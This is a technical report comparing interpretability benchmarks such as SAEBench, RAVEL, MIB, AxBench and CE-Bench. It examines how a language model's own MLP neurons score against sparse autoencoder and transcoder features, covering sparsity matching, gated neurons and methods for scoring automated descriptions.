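# Benchmarks for the quality and faithfulness of interpretable features, and what they show when learned features are compared with a model's own neurons

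## What is compared, and which benchmarks do the measuring

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. In a language model, these numbers are called activations. At every layer, the model has a vector of hundreds or thousands of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Reading such a vector directly tells researchers very little, so they break it into features. A feature is any unit of the model's internal activity that someone proposes to interpret. It consists of a rule for when the unit is active and a direction, in the space of activation vectors, that the unit writes or represents.

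A model's own training produces neurons and weight vectors that can serve as features. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead trained a second network on the model's activations, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and used its units as the features. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that few studies had systematically checked whether the learned features are any better than the ones already in the model. The second network requires extra computation, adds an error of its own, and may contain features that the model lacks, so there is little reason to train it unless it brings some gain.

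### The features a model already has

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector that passes from the first layer to the last.

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. With the second multiplication written out term by term, the layer is a weighted sum:

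FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b, where aᵢ = φ(x · kᵢ + cᵢ)

Here x is the input vector, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, cᵢ and b are constant offsets, and φ is the nonlinearity. The activation of MLP neuron i is aᵢ. We call vᵢ, which is row i of the second matrix, the neuron's value vector. The number of neurons, n, is typically four times the length of x. Many newer models use a gated version in which aᵢ is a product of two terms and can be negative, but the sum has the same form.

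So the layer is already a decomposition into features, in which each neuron has a rule (how well x matches kᵢ) and a direction (vᵢ). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described the layer as a memory in which kᵢ is a key that detects a pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value stored under that key. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text prefixes with the highest activation and had graduate students look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. The patterns were mostly shallow in lower layers, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and more often topics in upper layers, such as television shows.

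Other figures from the same study are less encouraging for reading a model neuron by neuron. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, so the layer's output was a sum of hundreds of terms. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's output was not the top token for any single value vector. Explaining one output therefore requires accounting for many neurons together, many of which respond to more than one thing.

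### Why researchers train a second network

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives polysemanticity as the reason why nobody can simply assign one neuron to each concept. The usual explanation of polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little.

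A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) packed 16,384 directions into such a space, and the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averaged about 0.15. If one of two such neighbours is active at strength 10, a reading along the other picks up about 1.5. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. If language models pack directions in the same way, a concept lies along a direction that runs across many neurons, each neuron takes part in many concepts, and the single neuron is a poor unit of analysis. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?*, however, that other researchers have contested the assumption that concepts correspond to linear directions at all.

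A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions without labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line, the encoder, maps the activation vector x to a much longer vector h, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original vector from h. Training lowers a loss that combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the total activity in h. The penalty drives most entries to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is the latent's direction. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Among later designs, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest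 latents, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild the vector from each of several nested subsets of its latents, which encourages the smallest subset to represent general concepts.

Like the feed-forward layer's output, x̂ is a sum of activations times directions, plus an offset. The neurons and value vectors come from training the language model to predict text, while the latents and their directions come from training another network to copy the model's activations sparsely.

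A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, again with few active latents. It approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes a vector that the model has already computed. Ye and colleagues therefore treat the transcoder as the closest learned counterpart of the feed-forward layer.

Either network can reach a low loss without learning meaningful latents. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with exactly one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would be a lookup table and would not improve anyone's understanding of the model.

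### Three claims about features

A claim that features are interpretable or faithful can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The description claim is that a written description fits a feature's activity, for example that a feature labeled "time ranges" is active on time ranges and little else. The claim is about correlation between text and activity, and it holds only for the kind of text on which it was checked. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 result by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset that supplied the examples.

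The reproduction claim is that the features together reproduce the model's behaviour. To test it, a researcher replaces an activation vector with the version rebuilt from the features, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output. Many papers instead use a weaker test, which measures how much of the variance in the activations the rebuilt vector explains. Neither test evaluates individual features. The full set of neurons in a feed-forward layer passes both by construction, because their weighted sum is the layer's output. An SAE always falls somewhat short, and Huang and colleagues point out that it is less faithful to the model when its reconstruction loss is larger.

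The mechanism claim, the most demanding of the three, is that the features are units the model itself computes with. This requires that a feature exist in the model and not only in the second network, and that changing it change the model's output in the way its supposed role predicts. A neuron does exist in the model, but it may not be a unit of meaning, because under superposition the model could be computing with a direction across many neurons.

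*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of an SAE that reconstructs its data well but recovers the true features poorly. The test used artificial data in which the true directions are known. A BatchTopK SAE with a budget of 100 active latents explained 89% of the variance, but the mean best-match cosine between true and learned directions was only 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. A TopK SAE with the same budget explained 95% of the variance and reached a cosine of 0.83, so better recovery was possible on this data. The difference in explained variance gave little indication of how much the two SAEs differed in recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a similar result for matching pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one after another. Reconstruction improved, but the SAEs failed to learn the true features.

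### The main benchmarks

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature. They include SAEBench, a suite of metrics for SAEs, and RAVEL, a dataset of entities and their attributes, such as cities and their countries, continents and languages. Another is SynthSAEBench, which provides the 16,384 artificial directions described above.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has two tracks. One scores circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that are supposed to carry out a task. The other scores features on whether they encode a specific intermediate variable, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The tasks include multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and grade-school science, and the second track also uses part of RAVEL.

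*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model towards it. Its concepts, 500 for each of four layers, come from the published labels of an existing set of SAEs, and another language model wrote the training and test texts.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) built *CE-Bench* from 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. It measures how latents respond to the contrast, without using a language model as judge.

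| Benchmark | What it scores | Units and models | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) | Eight metrics, from accuracy of descriptions to recovery of the model's loss | SAE latents; Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | Description and reproduction; mechanism in part |
| RAVEL (Huang and colleagues) | Whether changing a feature changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone | Raw dimensions, principal components, SAE latents, supervised directions; Llama2-7B | Mechanism |
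| MIB (Mueller and colleagues) | Whether a circuit reproduces behaviour on a task; whether features carry a given variable | Circuits, raw dimensions, principal components, SAE latents, supervised directions; Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small | Reproduction (circuits) and mechanism (variables) |
| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Detection of a concept; steering towards it | SAE latents and supervised directions, with prompting and fine-tuning for reference; instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Description; mechanism only weakly |
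| CE-Bench (Gulko and colleagues) | Differences in latent activity between paired stories | SAE latents; chiefly Gemma-2-2B | Description, indirectly |
| SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | Recovery of known directions and of when they are active | SAE latents; artificial data, no language model | Mechanism, under artificial conditions |

The assignments in the last column are a matter of judgement, and steering is the least obvious. Adding a direction to a model's activations can make it write about baseball even if the model doesn't use that direction when it writes about baseball without steering. CE-Bench produces no descriptions, so its score is a proxy for how well features can be described. CE-Bench also tunes one term of its score to agree with SAEBench, which raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.55 to 0.71, so their agreement is not independent support for either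 benchmark.

Papers also differ in what they mean by a neuron. In this report, an MLP neuron is one coordinate of the feed-forward block's hidden layer, after the nonlinearity. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single dimension of any hidden vector, including the residual stream, where no nonlinearity has acted on the coordinate. Their best results came from a supervised method that searches for directions across dimensions, which is consistent with the idea that single coordinates don't correspond to single meanings. SAE latents, which are meant to provide such directions without supervision, did no better than the raw dimensions. This is serious evidence against SAEs on those tasks, but it doesn't show how they compare with MLP neurons.

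An AxBench score depends on a latent's label and settings as well as the latent itself, so a good latent with a bad label can score poorly. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive with simple baselines at either detection or steering. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the steering test with latents that they had selected and labelled using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, so better labels may not account for the whole gain.

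SynthSAEBench is the only one of the six built entirely on known features. It cannot show how learned features compare with a model's own neurons, because its data is artificial and involves no language model. Its best use may be to check the other metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this kind of check, using both deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect set of features.

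### What SAEBench contains

SAEBench deserves a closer look because most comparisons between SAEs and neurons borrow its metrics. Karvonen and colleagues sort them into four groups.

Concept detection has two metrics. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a given concept, such as sentiment. Feature absorption measures gaps in a latent's coverage, such as when a latent for words that start with S is inactive on some of them because a more specific latent is active instead. Interpretability has one metric, the automated interpretability score, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where it will be active. Reconstruction is measured by loss recovered, which is how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations, and is interpreted alongside L0.

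The remaining four benchmarks measure disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents. Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting latents rids a classifier of an unwanted signal, such as gender in a classifier of professions. Targeted probe perturbation extends that test to many classes. The fourth is RAVEL, adapted for SAEs.

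Only three of the suite's eight metrics (loss recovered, unlearning and RAVEL) depend on what the language model outputs. The other five use activations, sometimes with a classifier or a judge. An SAE could therefore do well on most of the suite without much evidence that its latents affect the model's behaviour.

*SAEBench* also released more than 200 SAEs along with its metrics. An online post of the same title by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a beta version of the suite in December 2024. Its March 2025 update lists seven SAE designs, each trained at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity (L0 from roughly 20 to 640). The SAEs read layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. Within the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs beat the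 other designs on several of the disentanglement and concept-detection metrics but did slightly worse on reconstruction. Ranking the designs by reconstruction alone would have hidden this advantage, and the researchers chose not to merge the metrics into a single number.

They also caution that most of the metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model. Scoring neurons goes beyond that purpose but is simple to do. Ye and colleagues substituted each neuron's activation for a latent and its value vector for a decoder direction. But the SAEs in the collection read the residual stream, which accumulates the output of every earlier layer, while a value vector belongs to one feed-forward layer. A published SAEBench score for one of these SAEs and a new score for neurons would therefore describe decompositions of two different vectors. Ye and colleagues instead used SAEs trained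 on feed-forward outputs.

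## Preparing neurons and learned features for the same test

To score neurons with a benchmark built for SAEs, a researcher must decide which of the model's internal values count as neurons, how many of them may be active at once, and which learned dictionary to compare them with. These decisions can strongly affect the result. When Ye and colleagues scored how accurately written descriptions matched features, setting all but ten of a layer's neurons to zero closed most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents.

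### Which numbers count as neurons

In Gemma-2-2B, the residual stream and the output of each feed-forward block have 2,304 coordinates at each token, while the hidden layer inside each block has 9,216. Papers have used each of the three as the baseline for learned features.

Mueller and colleagues took their neurons mostly from the residual stream, and for one task from the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The raw units that match the SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues are also residual coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on circuits used MLP outputs, taken after the second matrix, as its baseline. They instead used the activations before that matrix, as Ye and colleagues did.

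Of the three, only the MLP activations come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity, which gives their coordinates a special status. The architecture doesn't favour any particular coordinates for the residual stream. Applying the same rotation to every vector in the stream, and adjusting all the weight matrices that read from it or write to it, leaves the model's computation unchanged apart from some details of the normalisation layers, even though each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones.

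By contrast, a rotation inside the feed-forward block can change what the layer computes. Without a rotation, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers call the basis of hidden neurons privileged, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinates.

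Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this is why their circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from MLP activations than from MLP outputs. Even in a privileged basis, though, a neuron can have several meanings.

Results on one kind of neuron therefore don't carry over to another. For example, a circuit study that found SAE latents much sparser than MLP outputs would not have shown that the latents are sparser than MLP neurons.

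### Wrapping a feed-forward layer as an SAE

SAEBench accepts a custom SAE, which is code with an encode step and a decode step. Ye and colleagues wrote one that wraps the feed-forward layer. Their encode step feeds a vector into the layer and records the activations after the nonlinearity and any gating. The decode step puts a set of activations back at that point and records the layer's output. The wrapped layer behaves like a transcoder rather than an SAE because it does not reconstruct its input.

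Ye and colleagues tested plain, top-k and normalised versions of this wrapper. In the plain version, every activation passes through unchanged, so the reconstruction is exact. Smooth nonlinearities rarely output an exact zero, so almost every neuron has a nonzero activation on every token. In the top-k version, the encode step keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The main experiments used k = 10.

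The normalised version corrects for the lengths of the value vectors. SAE decoder directions typically have length 1, so a latent's activation is also the size of its contribution to the output. A neuron contributes aᵢvᵢ, and the size of that depends on vᵢ too. In a ReLU layer, one could double a neuron's input weights and offset and halve its value vector. The layer's output would stay the same, but the neuron's activation would double. Normalising removes this arbitrariness by moving the length into the activation:

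hᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖, ṽᵢ = vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖, so that hᵢṽᵢ = aᵢvᵢ

Consider a layer with only four neurons.

| Neuron | Activation | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

With k = 1, ranking by activation keeps neuron 1, while ranking by contribution keeps neuron 2. With k = 2, ranking by activation keeps neurons 1 and 4, while ranking by contribution keeps neurons 1 and 2. If the value vectors are orthogonal, the squared length of the full sum is 7.29. Keeping only neuron 1 loses 69% of it, and keeping only neuron 2 loses 45%.

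The result depends on when the scaling happens, which Ye and colleagues describe in two ways. The equation in their main text multiplies each activation by the length of its value vector before the top-k selection, which would keep neuron 2. The implementation in their appendix leaves the encode step unchanged and multiplies by the length only on decoding, after the selection has kept neuron 1. In that form, normalising cannot change which neurons remain, and the decoded output is the same as without it. Ye and colleagues found that normalising made little difference, as expected from this implementation. It is still unknown whether ranking by contribution helps.

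A researcher who wants the version in the equation has to put the scaling into the encode step. The scaling would also affect plain neurons' results on some metrics. For example, sparse probing picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, so multiplying each neuron by a different constant can change which neurons it picks.

### Gated layers and the two signs of a neuron

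In a gated layer, each neuron has two vectors of input weights, called gate and up:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = σ(g) u

Here σ is a smooth function such as SiLU, which is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. Because the activation is a product, the neuron has no single encoder vector like that of an SAE latent. The activation can also be strongly negative. With SiLU, g = 3 and u = 3 give an activation of about 8.6, and g = 3 and u = −3 give about −8.6.

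The remedy that Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, propose is to treat each sign as a feature of its own. They observed that strong activations mostly have a positive g, with u positive about as often as negative. In that range a is roughly gu, and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up

When u is positive and about as large as g, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate. When u is negative and of similar size, it points along w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. The sign of the second direction needs care in code, because the inputs that make the neuron strongly negative lie along its reverse, w_gate − w_up.

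In 300 neurons sampled from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched this prediction. The approximation does not hold for weak activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski limit their claims to strong ones. They also describe the two effective encoders as nearly orthogonal, reasoning that w_up and w_gate are. The sum and difference of two vectors are orthogonal when the vectors have equal length, so the lengths are worth checking too.

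Splitting a neuron by sign gives two features:

h⁺ = max(a, 0), with direction +v

h⁻ = max(−a, 0), with direction −v

At most one of them is active on a given token, and together they reproduce av exactly. Arora and colleagues likewise mark each neuron in their circuits with a plus or a minus. One of their neurons, in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is described only on its negative side, as responding to the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals.

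Without the split, neurons are at a disadvantage, because a description of one neuron may have to cover two unrelated kinds of activity. A ReLU SAE latent is never negative, so its description has only one kind to cover. A neuron can also be selected for negative activity that is never scored. Ye and colleagues ranked neurons by absolute value, so a strongly negative neuron could take one of the ten places, but they counted a feature as active only where its activation was above zero.

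For comparisons with learned dictionaries, Shabalin and Piotrowski advise splitting neuron activations by sign and keeping the top k, with k around 64. They select the top k separately in each layer because no single activation threshold suits the whole model. In Qwen 3, the threshold implied by a given k grows by an order of magnitude from early layers to late ones. For tests that run the model on the pruned output, they also train a linear map to correct that output, so the neuron baseline then requires training.

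### Matching sparsity

Comparing plain neurons with a sparse SAE favors the neurons on some metrics and the SAE on others. The neurons automatically have better reconstruction, but they use thousands of active features per token. They probably do worse on descriptions, because the judge has to predict where a feature is active, and a neuron with small positive values across much of the text is hard to describe. Density may help them detect concepts, because a classifier can use small differences in activation that top-k would set to zero. Ye and colleagues' neurons did worse at concept detection after top-k.

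Density can also undermine a blind human evaluation. One of Ye and colleagues' annotators tried to guess which of four sources a feature came from, using only the texts that activated it most. The annotator recognised plain neurons 86% of the time, by the size and variability of their activations rather than by what they represented, but recognised top-k neurons only 28% of the time, close to chance.

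The solution is to compare both sides at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing SAEs at several values between 20 and 200, because many scores correlate strongly with sparsity, and the same reasoning applies to neurons. For neurons, k sets L0 directly, but for an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, L0 depends on how training goes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. Researchers can also change an SAE's L0 without any training by moving its threshold. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does this for a control SAE with random weights, tuning its threshold to an L0 of about 25 to match the trained SAE it came from.

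With a published SAE, the simplest way to choose k is to measure the SAE's L0 on the evaluation text and use that number. This matches only the average, since a JumpReLU dictionary can have 20 active latents on one token and 100 on the next, while top-k always keeps the same number. In one test, Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this problem by keeping the same number of neurons at each token as the transcoder had active features.

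Ye and colleagues' main comparison used either all of the neurons or ten of them, against SAEs and transcoders with an L0 of about 100, so sparsity was not matched. The ten neurons' poor reconstruction is therefore partly due to having fewer active units. Ye and colleagues also tried other values of k, the number of neurons used, but changing k moved scores in different directions on different metrics, so no single k is fair on all of them.

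Shabalin and Piotrowski's paper is also unclear about whether the neurons in its probing comparison were dense. The main text describes them as reduced to the top k, but the caption to the results calls them dense. Density may help a probe, so this leaves some doubt about how much of the neurons' advantage on that test would remain at equal L0.

### Matching width, layer and training site

The main comparisons also differ in the number of features on each side and in where the learned network was trained.

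| Comparison | Neurons | Learned features | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 MLP neurons per layer | 16,384 SAE latents on the feed-forward output; a transcoder of the same width | All neurons or the top 10; learned L0 near 100 |
| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, besides other raw coordinates | About 32,000 SAE latents at each of three sites, including the MLP output | Comparison by number of units in the circuit |
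| Shabalin and Piotrowski, Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 MLP neurons per layer, split into 20,480 features | About 262,000 transcoder latents | Top-k, at equal L0 in some tests |
| Mueller and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B | Residual-stream coordinates | SAE latents | A trained mask selects the features |

Width matters because many tests search a dictionary for the best feature for a concept, and a wider dictionary offers more candidates. Width also affects how often features are active. At an L0 of 64, the average feature is active on 0.31% of tokens in a dictionary of 20,480 features, but on only 0.024% in a dictionary of 262,144. This difference can affect comparisons because features that are rarely active may be easier to describe.

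Researchers cannot widen a trained model's feed-forward layer, so to match widths they have to change the size of the learned dictionary. Splitting each neuron by the sign of its activation turns the 9,216 neurons in a Gemma-2-2B layer into 18,432 features, which is close to the 16,384 latents in Ye and colleagues' SAE. Equal width may still be unfair to the learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with a width expansion factor below four, so a comparison at equal width is best run alongside one with a wider dictionary.

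The nominal width can also overstate how many latents are in use, because some are dead, meaning they are never active on the test text. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a JumpReLU transcoder with about a million latents, but only about 262,000 were active on a sample of about 200,000 tokens. Reporting the number of live features on each side shows the dictionaries' effective sizes.

The neurons and learned features should also describe the same vector, so MLP neurons should be compared with a transcoder, or an SAE trained on feed-forward outputs, from the same layer. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, which rescales each coordinate. For Gemma 3, the transcoders in Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs and transcoders, predict the output after normalisation, whereas the neurons' value vectors describe it before normalisation.

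Ye and colleagues therefore include the normalisation in their decode step. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compare how the layer and a transcoder respond to small input changes, they divide the transcoder's directions by the normalisation weights. They report that without this step, fewer than ten neurons or latents aligned with those weights would dominate the comparison at many layers.

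## Testing whether a feature can be described in words

The claim that a feature can be described in words is the easiest of the three claims about features to test, because it takes only text, recorded activations and a language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the field's preference for learned dictionaries over neurons largely to scores from such tests. How much better the dictionaries score depends a good deal on which of a feature's activations the researcher samples.

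### From activating texts to a score

The usual procedure has four steps. The researcher first runs the model over a large body of text, records the tokens on which the feature is active, and keeps short excerpts around them. A language model, called the explainer, then reads some of the excerpts and describes what they have in common. Next, a judge, often the same language model, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on excerpts the explainer did not see. Finally, the researcher compares the predictions with the recorded activations.

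In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to describe every neuron in GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. In their scoring method, called simulation, the judge uses the description to predict how active the neuron is on each token, on a scale of about ten levels. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

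According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. They also rose with more capable explainers. A low score can therefore result from a weak explainer as well as from a feature that is hard to describe.

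*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same kind of description. It treated each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores from GPT-4 had high error rates. The neurons also had little causal effect on how the model handled the described concepts.

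Simulation is expensive because the judge must produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five cheaper scores. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. It also found that the models' descriptions were similar to those written by people, a better result than OpenAI had reported the year before.

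Detection and fuzzing are the two most common lower-compute scores. Suppose a feature is active on the name of the month in a date, and the explainer has described it as "dates in historical writing".

In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. It would probably accept "The treaty was signed in March 1919" and reject "The river floods the lower fields", both correctly.

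In fuzzing, every excerpt activates the feature and has some tokens marked. The judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. If "1919" is marked instead of "March", the judge can't tell from the description that the mark is wrong, so it answers incorrectly. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) interpret a high detection score with a low fuzzing score to mean that the description captures the context but misses the pattern in the tokens.

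A third score, the embedding score, uses no judge. A separate model converts the description and each excerpt into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating excerpt is closer to the description than a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on all three scores, so a detection score of 0.6 is much less impressive than a simulation score of 0.6.

Another of the five, intervention scoring, evaluates descriptions of the effects of changing a feature. Paulo and colleagues found that it accounts for some features that the other scores miss. A feature may have a clear effect on the next word even though the texts that activate it have nothing obvious in common.

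Researchers are still improving the explainer. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a small structured language and found that the descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used an agent to propose several competing descriptions and test them with targeted prompts. Its descriptions were better than those written in a single pass, both for Gemma-2 models and for MLP neurons in transformers with sparse weights. A comparison between neurons and latents should therefore use the same explainer, prompt and number of excerpts for both. Otherwise, part of the difference in scores may come from how the descriptions were written.

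### How sampling decides the score

Even with the same explainer and judge, the choice of excerpts can change a score substantially. Suppose a test set has ten excerpts that activate a feature strongly, ten that activate it less strongly, and ten controls that don't activate it. The feature's description fits all ten of the strong excerpts but only four of the weaker ones. The judge follows the description exactly and rejects all ten controls.

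| Excerpts in the test | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest and ten controls | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Ten weaker and ten controls | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
| All thirty | 24 of 30 | 0.80 |

All three rows use the same feature and description. In a study that sampled only the strongest activations, the description would appear perfect, even though it misses 30% of the activating excerpts.

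Accuracy also depends on the number of controls. With 90 controls instead of ten, the judge would still miss the same six activations but would get 104 of 110 excerpts right, an accuracy of 0.95. Reporting accuracy separately for activating excerpts and controls is safer.

Sampling also affects the description, because an explainer given only the strongest activations has no information about the weaker ones. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activations into four groups by strength and took five excerpts from each, a practice they credit to Paulo and colleagues.

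Drawing text at random does not solve the problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has roughly a 90% chance of containing none on which the feature is active. A judge could then answer "inactive" every time and score perfectly, even if the description mentioned only Socrates. If a feature is active almost everywhere, the sample contains hardly any inactive tokens on which its description could fail.

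Simulation is also weaker when a feature has an outlier activation. If the largest activation is 100 and the scale has ten equal steps, activations of 2 and 9 get the same label, so the test cannot show whether a description distinguishes between them.

Zhang and Wang's alternative is DAME, short for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. It splits each feature's activations into low, medium and high groups. Each question contains one excerpt from each group, and the judge uses the description to rank the excerpts by how strongly they activate the feature. The score is the share of questions in which the judge puts all three in the right order. Random ordering would score about 17%, since three items have six possible orders.

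To check this design, Zhang and Wang built 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct description and a false one that swapped high and medium activations. Both descriptions were right about which texts activated the feature. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, binned simulation for 67, and binary fuzzing for at most 22. Binary scoring was bound to do poorly on this test because its labels don't record activation strength. This is not a serious fault for someone who only needs to know whether a feature is active.

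### Tests that need no description

A coherent feature can score badly because its description is poor, so some tests skip the description and have the judge compare excerpts directly. In an intruder test, the judge sees several excerpts that activate a feature and one that does not, and tries to pick the odd one out. With four activating excerpts and one intruder, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

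In a sort test, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts for each of two features, then one more excerpt. The model had to decide which feature the last excerpt belonged to. Guessing would be right half the time.

A high sort score does not require a feature to have a single meaning. Suppose feature A has ten unrelated and equally common meanings. Any given meaning then has a 65% chance of appearing among the ten excerpts on display. If the judge recognises every match and guesses otherwise, it will be right 83% of the time on excerpts from A. Sort tests measure whether features can be told apart, and are most informative for comparing two sets of features under the same conditions.

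CE-Bench dispenses with the judge as well, although GPT-4.1 wrote its stories. Each of its subjects has five pairs of stories that treat it from contrasting angles. For one pair, let V₁ and V₂ be the average activations of all latents over the tokens of each story. Gulko and colleagues compute two quantities:

C = |V₁ − V₂|

D = |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂) over all pairs|

C is large for a latent that responds to the contrast between the stories, and D is large for a latent whose activity on this subject is unusual. Gulko and colleagues rescale the entries of each vector to lie between 0 and 1, add the largest entry of C to the largest entry of D, and subtract 0.25 times a measure of the SAE's sparsity. A reimplementation should rescale each latent over the story pairs, because if the rescaling ran over the latents of a single pair, the largest entry would always be 1.

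CE-Bench ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order as SAEBench's automated interpretability score, where chance would give 50%. TopK SAEs and p-anneal SAEs, which change their sparsity penalty during training, scored highest. Whether an SAE read attention outputs, MLP outputs or the residual stream made little difference.

Scores also rose as SAEs widened from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Gulko and colleagues take this as evidence that wider SAEs separate concepts better. They may be right, but the score is a maximum over latents, so a wider SAE can score higher just because it has more latents to choose from. The score also uses only the most responsive latent for each pair, so it gives little information about the rest of the dictionary.

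### Neurons against learned features

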